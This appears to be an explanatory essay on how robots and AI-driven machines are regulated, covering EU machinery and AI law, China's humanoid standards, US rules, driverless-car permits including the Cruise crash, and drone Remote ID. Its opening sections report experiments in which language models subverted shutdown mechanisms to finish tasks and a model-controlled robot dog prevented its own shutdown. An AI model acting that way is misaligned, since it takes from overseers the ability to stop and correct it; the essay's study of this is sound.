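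*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a more pessimistic theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural replies reject this assumption. He also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has made a request. For example, his dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked.

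### How current models respond to being stopped

Researchers have to find out by experiment whether people can stop language models, because these models do not keep a table of rewards or calculate the value of deferring. For *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. As Thorstad describes the set-up, the models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that continuing would shut them down. Several sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish.

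According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, all from 2025, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Asking them to comply reduced this to 2% or less in two of them. The third, Grok 4, still resisted in 72% of trials, and its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is where a robot manufacturer would probably put it.

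Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a similar test in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. After seeing a person press the shutdown button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation.

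Thorstad doubts that the maths trials are strong evidence about catastrophic risk, because they used a single task with no serious harm at stake and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He also cites a Google DeepMind team that eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should shut themselves down. Much of the resistance may therefore have been confusion about which instruction took priority. This is a good reply to the claim that models want to survive, but it is less reassuring for a robot maker, because a bystander who presses a stop button will not first explain that it overrides other instructions. A hardware emergency stop that cuts power to the motors avoids a weakness of both experiments, in which the shutdown ran through software that the model could interfere with.

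Vision-language-action models (VLAs) fail to stop because their training rarely includes standing still. Jang, Choi and colleagues explain in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) that every demonstration starts with an instruction and ends with a completed task, and that some developers delete the moments without movement. They tested six models in a simulated kitchen, with 200 runs each. When the instruction was blank, the robot moved in every run, and five of the models completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of runs. Two models were also told to do impossible things, such as eat the cream cheese, and completed an unrequested task in 61% and 73% of runs.

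Jang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *A written rule.* Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six models. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before.
- *A gate.* Software compares the movements the model proposes for the given instruction with those it proposes for a blank one, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. This held the arm in at least 96% of runs without a real task for five models, and wrongly blocked up to 5% of real instructions. With the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of nonsense ones.
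- *Further training.* Examples of holding still stopped the robot from completing tasks when the instruction was blank or meaningless, but the arm often drifted. The robot still moved in every run when asked for an object that was not there.

Stopping partway through a task is harder still. *DeRail* (2026), a study of instructions that change during a task, gave a VLA 100 short demonstrations of holding still and then told it to "remain still" in the middle of various jobs. Over the next 100 control steps, about five seconds, the robot's hand travelled 41 cm on average and ended an average of 23 cm from where it had been. It ended at least 10 cm away in all 50 runs. *DeRail* attributes this largely to the camera images. In a related test, a robot told to remain still as it approached a bowl lifted the bowl in all 20 runs. It still lifted the bowl in 17 of 20 runs when the researchers masked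 everything except the robot and the bowl, but in none when they froze the camera images at the start of the job. The robot seems to have responded more to the image of its gripper near the bowl than to the instruction.

A robot trained to refuse a task may also fail to stop safely once the task has begun. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let an ordinary model begin a forbidden task and then handed control to one trained not to do it. Some of these retrained models never turned on a stove when they had control from the start, but did so every time they took over partway through. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

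Liu and colleagues' own method replaces every action in demonstrations of the forbidden task with holding the arm still and leaving the gripper as it was. The model learns from these alongside normal demonstrations of permitted tasks. After a handover, it completed forbidden tasks in 1.3% of runs, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and dropped nothing. The team checked beforehand, with a scripted stop, that holding still was safe in these tasks. The method suits only such tasks, so a robot holding a pan over a flame would need a different response.

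On this evidence, a spoken "stop" is a useful way to change a robot's task but cannot serve as its emergency stop.

### Freezing, planned changes and fresh approval

The simplest way to keep a robot from learning to avoid its stop button after sale is to end its learning before sale. Orseau and Armstrong note that interrupting a policy that has finished learning the best behaviour introduces no bias. But freezing the policy also preserves whatever the robot learned earlier, so a VLA that ignores "remain still" when sold will keep ignoring it.

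A frozen model appeals to inspectors mainly because test results continue to apply to the software in use. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves after deployment, explains that safety standards assume behaviour that is fixed and certified in advance. If the behaviour can change, an inspector has to approve the process that changes it, and the standards offer no clear way to do that or to recertify the robot later.

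A frozen model cannot correct errors found in use. A warehouse robot might reliably detect standing people but sometimes miss a worker kneeling to pick up a box. Every copy would keep that fault, however many near misses occurred. The manufacturer could slow the robots down, or collect images of kneeling workers and train a new model in its own laboratory, but installing that model would change the approved product. Developers of medical software faced this problem earlier. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) reports from its authors' experience that EU regulators favoured locking self-learning systems, and argues that this severely limits what machine learning can do.

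A regulator can compromise by approving a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and how they could affect the device's risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a surgical robot might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new cameras but not to add a new kind of operation.

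*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar provision in the EU's AI Act. A change needs no new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements, if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. This suits planned updates better than continuous learning. A robot that adjusts itself a little every day may stay within agreed limits even though nobody can predict exactly how it will change. The European Commission had not yet said whether such gradual changes count as "foreseen".

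A plan also has to require testing of each new model, because a regulator who approves a training recipe after seeing one model can't assume that another model trained the same way will behave similarly. Jang and colleagues trained three copies of the same model with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. They then gave the copies various inputs that contained no real task. Depending on the input, one copy kept its arm in place in 87.5% to 100% of runs, another in 25% to 81%, and the third in only 1% to 57%.

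The strictest option is to require fresh approval for every change. This covers unforeseen faults and improvements, and an assessor examines the whole machine again. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only to hold still during a forbidden task learned to do so almost perfectly but could no longer complete any of the permitted tasks in the test. An assessor who checked only the corrected fault would have missed this. The drawback is delay. While the manufacturer waits for approval, robots that fail to detect kneeling workers either stay in service or stand idle.

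For known weaknesses, I think the best default is planned changes with fixed tests, with fresh approval for anything outside the plan. The case of the kneeling worker suits a planned change because a manufacturer can foresee that its robot will meet unfamiliar postures and can set a detection rate that every new version must reach. Either route also needs a record of what changed and what effect it had. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* notes that such changes are easier to audit when they are outside the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts), for instance in a separate piece of code.

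### What counts as "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation, most of which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess some high-risk products that use machine learning, whereas manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, lists these products as safety components that rely on machine learning to keep people safe and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in.

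The category depends on what the learned part does. A network that detects people and triggers a stop is there to ensure safety, unlike one that decides how to grip a box, and it needs outside assessment if it counts as self-evolving. Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts when a person is nearby, and it might need this assessment if a manufacturer relied on the halt as a safety function.

*Embodied AI* (2025) cites the legal scholar Tobias Mahler, who sees the phrase as an attempt to make the Regulation future-proof. But the Regulation does not define it, according to Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company. The phrase could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or it could also cover models that learned before sale and have been frozen since. Most learned systems in machinery are frozen, so only the broader reading would cover them.

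Intertek favours the broad reading. It argues that the risk comes from behaviour that training produced and no engineer specified, and that this risk remains after the learning stops. For example, a frozen network that detects anomalies still has to respond to patterns it has never seen. Intertek has a commercial interest in a wide category because it sells assurance services for AI systems.

The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", since a frozen model does not evolve. It also gives manufacturers a reason to freeze their models, which the broad reading removes by requiring outside assessment of frozen models too. But the narrow reading would let a manufacturer assess its own learned person detector, however poorly understood, as long as the model stayed fixed. If the purpose is to have an independent body check safety functions that are hard to predict, the broad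 reading serves it better. Even so, "self-evolving" expresses that purpose poorly, and "trained on data" would have been clearer.

The dispute became more important in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the two laws fit together. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will be part of the Machinery Regulation instead of applying under the AI Act. Baker McKenzie expected official guidance on the Regulation during 2026. Until the meaning is settled, a cautious manufacturer can leave the safety function to a light curtain or another device that does not use machine learning, and use the trained model for everything else.

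## Approval before a robot can be sold

A robot's safety measures, whether a light curtain or a trained model, must be checked before the robot goes on sale. Under EU law, the manufacturer usually carries out this conformity assessment itself and signs a declaration, so most robots are sold without an authority's approval. The manufacturer is responsible if an inspector or an injured person later finds a fault.

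### The manufacturer's risk assessment

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to start with a risk assessment. Suppose a company builds a two-armed wheeled robot that packs boxes beside warehouse staff. The company first sets out the robot's intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as people riding on the base. It then lists the hazards and estimates how likely each is to injure someone and how severely.

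The company has to reduce these risks in a fixed order. It must first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, for example by making the arm lighter. It then adds protective measures, such as a laser scanner, for the risks that remain. Warnings and training come last, so a label telling workers not to kneel near the robot can't replace a sensor the company could have fitted.

For machines whose behaviour can change, the assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, as arising from an "intended evolution" of that behaviour. This helps less with changes that nobody intended or foresaw, which are harder to deal with than planned ones.

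### What the law requires of the machine

The risk assessment determines which of the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply. Several are mandated technical restrictions, and some of those on control systems read almost like a reply to the experiments on stopping learning machines:

- **Stopping.** Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
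- **Safety settings.** Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- **Task and space.** The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- **Correction.** It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
- **Records.** Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must last for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years.

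The requirements on task and space, on correction, and on decision data apply only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". People disagree about which machines that phrase covers.

The packing robot's task is easy to define, but the manufacturer of a home humanoid that takes spoken requests could define its task as "household work" and rule out almost nothing. The limit on where the robot can move is more useful for the humanoid, because an inspector can see whether it leaves the flat.

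A machine must normally cut the energy to its motors once it has stopped, but a walking humanoid may need power to stay balanced. The Machinery Regulation allows a powered stop where operation requires it, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A humanoid could therefore be allowed to keep balancing when it stops, but its maker must still show that the balancing software is reliable, and Ding and colleagues found no established way to do that.

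The requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible. This exception will rarely matter for a light curtain, but a manufacturer and an inspector could disagree for a long time about what the state of the art is for a trained model that recognises people.

### Technical standards and the choice of assessor

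Technical standards turn requirements such as "prevent hazardous situations" into criteria an engineer can measure, such as a maximum speed or a required reliability grade. Once the European Commission has published the reference of a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a machine built to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Companies may choose another solution, but they must then show that it is good enough. If the standards bodies fail to produce a standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect. According to EUROGIP, no harmonised machinery standards dealt with AI as of August 2026.

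Who assesses a product depends on whether it is listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. National governments designate the outside assessors, which are called notified bodies.

| Product | Examples | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | Robot arms and humanoids in general | The manufacturer |
| List, part B | Portable chainsaws, devices that detect people, logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
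| List, part A | Vehicle servicing lifts, safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning | Always a notified body |

A manufacturer of a part A product has three options. The notified body can examine a specimen of the design, and then the manufacturer makes sure that every unit matches the design. The notified body can also approve and audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine individually, which suits one-off installations.

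The list includes chainsaws but not robots as such. A humanoid whose every movement comes from a trained model can be sold on the manufacturer's own declaration that it complies, unless a learned system of the listed kind performs a safety function. If one does, and it is built into the robot, the notified body has to assess only that system. Focusing on safety functions is a reasonable use of scarce expertise if the conventional safety equipment can keep the model's actions from causing harm. It works less well for dangers that such equipment can't detect, such as the robot leaving medicine within a baby's reach.

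### The CE mark and checks after sale

The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product, and puts the CE mark on the machine. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. A CE mark without a number means that the manufacturer assessed the robot itself, though probably few buyers know this.

National market surveillance authorities can inspect products once they are on the market. If a country restricts a machine because it breaks the rules and nobody objects within three months, the other member states have to restrict it too. The Commission settles disputes. Authorities can also act when only the paperwork is at fault, for example when the declaration or the technical file is missing.

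Authorities can order the recall of a machine that meets every requirement if it turns out to be dangerous. This power matters for machines that learn. For example, if a robot's person detector passed every test in the standard but missed kneeling workers, an authority could order a recall without proving that the manufacturer had broken a rule.

Each European Union member state sets its own penalties, so they vary by country. They must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and may include criminal penalties for serious infringements.

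How much these rules deter violations depends on how often authorities inspect products, and good figures are scarce for machinery, let alone for robots. The Regulation requires the European Commission to report on whether the data it gets from member states are sufficient and comparable. Figures for other goods come from the Commission's December 2017 proposal for stricter market surveillance. It said that 32% of the toys, 58% of the electronics, 47% of the construction products and 40% of the personal protective equipment that authorities had inspected failed EU requirements on safety or consumer information.

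Those percentages overstate the danger, because inspectors tend to pick products they already suspect, and a missing label counts as a failure along with a real hazard. The figures also leave out the share of all products that were inspected. They do show that a CE mark on its own is weak evidence. A robot is harder to inspect than a toy, because its dangerous behaviour may appear only in a situation the inspector doesn't think to stage.

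### Type approval and a custodian for every robot

Englert and colleagues, whose proof about the railway switch led them to demand machine-checkable proofs of software, made this demand part of a wider, stricter scheme modelled on the rules for motor vehicles. The producer would need type approval before sale, which means that an authority would approve the design instead of accepting the producer's declaration. The conditions would depend on how well the machine can predict events, what it can do physically, which sensors and networks it can use, and how far people can control it from outside. For example, a machine with only an on/off switch would be treated differently from one that people can completely reprogram.

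Under the scheme, each robot would also have a legal custodian after sale, registered with a national or international authority and held responsible if the robot does wrong. Civilians would need to pass a qualification test for a licence to buy or operate an intelligent machine. Each machine would carry a secret cryptographic key in tamper-resistant hardware and use it to sign entries in its event log. Investigators could check the signatures with a matching public key held by the authority, so nobody could forge an entry after an accident without being detected.

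The EU procedure contains parts of this. A notified body's examination of a specimen resembles type approval, and the Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of interventions in their software. The procedure has no counterpart to the custodian, however. The manufacturer's duties concern the product, whereas a custodian would be a known person to turn to throughout the robot's working life, even if the manufacturer went bankrupt or a second owner changed the software.

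The proposal has drawbacks that Englert and colleagues do not consider. Requiring everyone who buys a robot vacuum cleaner to pass a qualification test would be absurd, so the authority would have to decide which robots require one. A custodian might also be blamed for behaviour that only the manufacturer could have prevented. The proposal also requires proof that the software meets a specification, but nobody can yet write one in full for a model that learned to tidy a kitchen from demonstrations. Such proof is realistic for a small safety controller, but requiring it for the whole robot would, for now, amount to a ban on robots that run on such models.

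### What changed in July 2026

Until July 2026, two EU laws were due to govern a safety system that used machine learning in a machine. The Machinery Regulation covered the machine, and the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI would have applied directly. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where almost none of that Act applies directly.

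In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters including risk management, training data, human oversight, logs, quality management, and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

The legislator's stated reason is that the two laws might overlap and that machinery needed a simpler framework. According to EUROGIP, this means a manufacturer should not have to assess its AI safety component under one law and then the complete machine under another.

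The legal text only partly supports this reason. For products that stayed under the AI Act's direct rules, such as toys and lifts, the manufacturer follows a single procedure, the assessment in the product's own law, which also covers the AI requirements. The same rule would have applied to machinery. A recital of the Digital Omnibus describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them". Manufacturers would still have had to reconcile two sets of definitions, requirements and standards, which is a real burden, but they would not necessarily have needed two full assessments of the same machine.

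The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), writing in Social Europe, objects that the change leaves a gap in workers' protection. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show why. The ETUC argues that machinery law has no equivalent of the AI-specific duties, that nobody knows how fully the Commission will transfer them, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such brakes altogether.

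The Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, the same day as the Commission's deadline for machinery. If the Commission meets that deadline, workers will wait no longer than they would have if machinery had stayed under those high-risk rules. The original timetable had all of the AI Act's rules in force by August 2027, so the one-year delay comes from the postponement, which also affects toys and lifts.

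A missed deadline would leave a period in which the AI Act no longer applies. Parliament and the Council of member states each have two months to object to the Commission's text, and can extend this by another two. To allow for all four months, the Commission has to finish by about the beginning of April 2028.

The ETUC is partly wrong about existing duties. Machinery law already restricts what self-evolving control systems may do and requires them to record safety decisions, so the forklift in the ETUC's example might well have a record. But the only purpose of that recording is to let the manufacturer prove conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. The clause gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see the record. Machinery law also has nothing yet like the AI Act's detailed rules on training data.

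The wording gives good grounds for the worry about an incomplete transfer, because it lets the Commission add only "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. A person detector that works less well on dark skin is clearly a safety problem, but a robot that serves some people more slowly than others may not be, and it is uncertain whether machinery law could include a rule against that. The AI Act's fines for breaching its high-risk rules, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, also no longer apply to machinery, and new safety requirements would not restore them.

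The forklift brake, however, still counts as a safety component. The European Union's new definition excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but expressly includes any AI whose failure would endanger people.

That is only the first of two conditions for being high-risk. The machine must also belong to a category for which the law provides outside assessment, and this second condition excludes far more robots. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies, includes a UK government memorandum stating that products missing from the Annex I list are outside the high-risk definition. If a humanoid's safety functions are conventional, the model that swings its arm falls outside the definition, even though that model's failure could hurt someone, and the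 requirements due in 2028 will not cover it. In the memorandum, the government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

The same memorandum partly supports the ETUC's complaint about how the change was made. The draft law that the UK government reviewed in January 2026 would not have amended the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission did no separate impact assessment, although it did publish a supporting analysis.

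### China's proposed mandatory standards

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan, with a target date of 2028, that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published in August 2026. Many of the planned standards would help companies build compatible products and have little to do with restriction. But China also has mandatory national standards, and companies may not make, import or sell products that fail to meet them.

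On 2 December 2026 the ministry announced a consultation on nine projects for such mandatory standards. The most unusual concerns ethical design. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list what it is meant to contain:

- a continuous reminder, whenever the robot is on, that it is a robot
- a one-click control that turns off its emotional mode
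- a ban on leading users into emotional dependence, and limits on excessive emotional companionship
- the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact
- automatic safeguards in private settings, encrypted biometric data, and irreversible deletion of data when the robot is scrapped
- a unique identifier that nobody can alter.

Two of the other eight projects cover electrical and mechanical safety (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). The remaining six cover chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, encryption, handling of sensitive personal data, the records a robot keeps, and management of the whole machine.

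None of this is in force. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and concerns the plan to write the standards, so the requirements may still change considerably. The ethics project is separate from the guidelines that the science ministry issued two days earlier. Those guidelines, described in Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), call for visible markers that identify robots as robots and for ways to pause or shut them down manually. They cover intelligent robots in general, but as guidance for research and development, not as a condition of sale.

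If the ethics standard becomes mandatory, it will turn much of the British principle about honest machines into features that a laboratory can test. For example, a tester can press the button and see whether the emotional mode ends. The ban on encouraging dependence is much harder to check, because dependence develops over months in somebody's home, and a robot that is merely pleasant company could also cause it. For inspectors to apply the ban consistently, the standard will need to name particular behaviours, such as pleading with the user not to switch the robot off.

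Robot makers are helping to write these rules. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) reports that the ministry's proposed 65-member committee included founders of the manufacturers Unitree and ZhiYuan as deputy chairs. This is normal, because standards work depends on people who know the machines, but those people also have an interest in rules that their products already meet.

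China's August plan defines humanoids partly by their human-like form, so a companion robot shaped like a seal could fall outside the ethics standard even though it creates the same attachment. The standard would, however, cover emotional manipulation and privacy at home. The EU's machinery requirements were written to prevent injury and mostly leave those issues to other laws.

### The United States

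No US federal agency has to approve a general-purpose robot before a company sells it, and the US has no equivalent of the CE mark for machinery. Requirements before sale depend on a robot's use or its parts. A surgical robot needs clearance or approval from the FDA. A robot with a radio transmitter needs authorisation under communications rules, but these cover matters such as interference, not whether the robot's arm can injure someone. The US block on foreign-made robots depends on where a machine comes from.

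In workplaces, the main duty falls on the employer, who must keep the site free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but inspectors can use it as evidence that a hazard was recognised. Workplace rules also require approval of electrical equipment, usually by a recognised private laboratory. This approval mainly covers the risks of shock and fire. For consumer products, federal law requires companies to report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and lets the government order a recall.

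A company could therefore sell the same humanoid in both Ohio and Germany without outside approval. The German sale would require a written risk assessment, a technical file that authorities can demand, and a signed declaration from the manufacturer. In Ohio, the first official check of the robot's safety might be an inspection after it has injured someone.

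## Permits, operating areas and identification

A company that may lawfully sell a robot can still need permission to use it in public. A permit can specify who may operate the robot, on which streets and in what weather, and an authority can withdraw it while the robots are in service. Driverless cars have the most developed permits. Approval of the car is a separate step. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles let each member state regulate how these vehicles circulate in traffic and how safely they operate in local transport services, so a model with EU-wide approval may still not be allowed to carry passengers in Lyon.

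### Where and when a car may drive itself

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. The British government's guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) gives as examples a list of streets, a town, or a condition such as "not in snow". When an authority writes those conditions into its approval, they become legal limits.

Limits on where a car may drive are fairly easy to enforce, because the company can leave all other streets out of the map the car uses to plan its route. Limits on weather are harder to enforce, because a car that sets off in rain may meet snow halfway, and it then has to recognise the snow and find somewhere safe to stop.

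The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a self-driving car partly by where it operates. A car passes the Act's test if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it. The government judges this for particular locations and circumstances, so a car may pass on motorways but not in a city centre. The authorisation must specify those locations and circumstances for each self-driving feature, and state whether someone must sit ready to take over.

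Under the test, a car drives "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Before authorising any car, the government must publish safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

### California's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. It adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles in each of the two testing stages, or 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles.

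Those distances are too short to show that a car is safe. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. A car with a death rate a hundred times higher would still probably finish its 100,000 test miles without a death.

The DMV also requires a safety case, a document that explains how the vehicle works and gives evidence on at least 14 areas of safety. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the DMV must find that a car poses no "unreasonable risk" before allowing deployment, a term the rules do not define. Officials therefore have wide discretion. A manufacturer needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days on which the cars run, and each modification requires more mileage and paperwork.

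Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer has to report collisions, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck in the road. It also reports miles driven, which are needed to calculate rates from the other figures. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. Emergency officials can electronically close an area, for example around a fire, and the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.

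The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, or impose narrower limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather. For example, a fleet that handles rain badly could lose permission to drive in rain but keep operating in other conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission has its own requirements for robotaxi companies. The new rules may change. Covington reports that the Teamsters union has promised legal action and that some design requirements may conflict with federal law.

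### From a crash to a sanction

California's best-known use of its powers came before these rules. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

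Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a crash. It was dangerous here because the car did not register that someone was underneath it. The official response took more than a year:

- **3 October 2023.** Cruise staff met DMV officials. According to the DMV, they did not show or mention the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. The DMV received a copy ten days later.
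- **24 October 2023.** The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect, because it judged the cars unsafe for public roads and believed that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days later, it halted its driverless cars across the country.
- **November 2023.** Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to correct how they respond after a collision.
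- **June 2024.** The Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information.
- **30 September 2024.** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, announced a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports.
- **November 2024.** Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested billions of dollars. The three fines totaled only about $2.1 million. The suspension was the heavier sanction because it took the driverless cars off California's roads 22 days after the crash, long before any regulator set a fine.

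Suspending a state permit affects operation only in that state, whereas a federal recall requires the manufacturer to correct a defect wherever the product is. For a driverless car, the correction can be a software update, so a recalled car may never be taken to a workshop.

Cruise was fined for what it told regulators, not for the collision. The DMV could see the woman trapped under the car only by watching Cruise's footage, so oversight depended on the company's honesty. Required data reports reduce this dependence only if somebody can check them against another source, such as a witness, a police report or a street camera.

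### The responsible company in Britain

Under the British Act, every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer of the driving system or the manufacturer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test, and must be reputable and financially sound. If a journey doesn't require anyone in the driving seat, a licensed operator must also oversee it and respond to problems. One company can hold both roles.

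A public register will record the responsible company for each authorisation, much as the British roboticists' fifth principle proposed for robots in general.

If a car commits a traffic infraction, the government can require the company to prevent a repeat, make amends to other road users or pay a penalty, without having to prove that anyone at the company was careless. This does not apply if the licensed operator's failure was the sole cause. The government can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and it can suspend on suspicion while it investigates. Compensation after accidents follows separate rules.

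These powers are stricter than the self-driving test. A car can pass the test with a low risk of committing infractions, but officials can suspend its authorisation after a single one. A car that performs exactly as the government expected could therefore lose its authorisation, and companies will have to rely on officials to use that power sensibly.

Under the Act, it can also be a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, which is the kind of conduct that got Cruise into trouble. The offence is aggravated if somebody dies or is seriously injured, and senior managers can be personally liable.

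Most of this was not yet in force at the end of 2026. The government intends to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. It brought the rules on passenger permits into effect early, on 15 May 2026, so that small pilot services could begin, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026).

During the pilots, the Vehicle Certification Agency assesses whether a car can drive itself, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency handles permits and enforcement. For a service that resembles a taxi in England, the local licensing authority must also consent. It can block the application by refusing with written reasons, but if it gives no reasons or doesn't reply within six weeks, it counts as having consented.

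London's first robotaxi service did not use the new permits. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars, which use software from the British company Wayve and are booked through Uber, have ordinary private hire licences. Those licences require a human driver. Licensed drivers were still aboard on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

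The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the consent stage gives the city too little control. The committee was not persuaded that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex streets. It wants the city's transport authority to issue and withdraw the permits itself and to set fleet limits, so that the authority can act on congestion as well as safety.

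### The UN regulation

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulation for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the regulation's main requirements. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report how its cars perform after sale. Each car must record safety data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

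The forum put identical rules into two treaties. Under the first, a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, as AFP explains in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition.

The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties object, which would take at least 13 countries. It therefore could not enter into force under that agreement before the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected the rules to do so about a month after the vote.

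Even then, the regulation will determine only whether a car is fit for sale. A manufacturer with the new approval will still need London's consent to run a taxi service there, or a DMV permit in California.

### Identification and built-in limits for drones

Nobody on the ground can read a number plate on a flying drone, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones that need registration to broadcast their identity by radio through a system called Remote ID. Pilots have had to comply since September 2023, and the FAA began full enforcement on 16 March 2024.

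A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts an identification number, its position, height and speed, and the location of its controller. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to a registered owner. The drone must test the transmitter before each flight and must not take off if the test fails. Owners of older drones can attach a separate broadcasting module. Otherwise, they may fly only in places the FAA has approved for drones without Remote ID.

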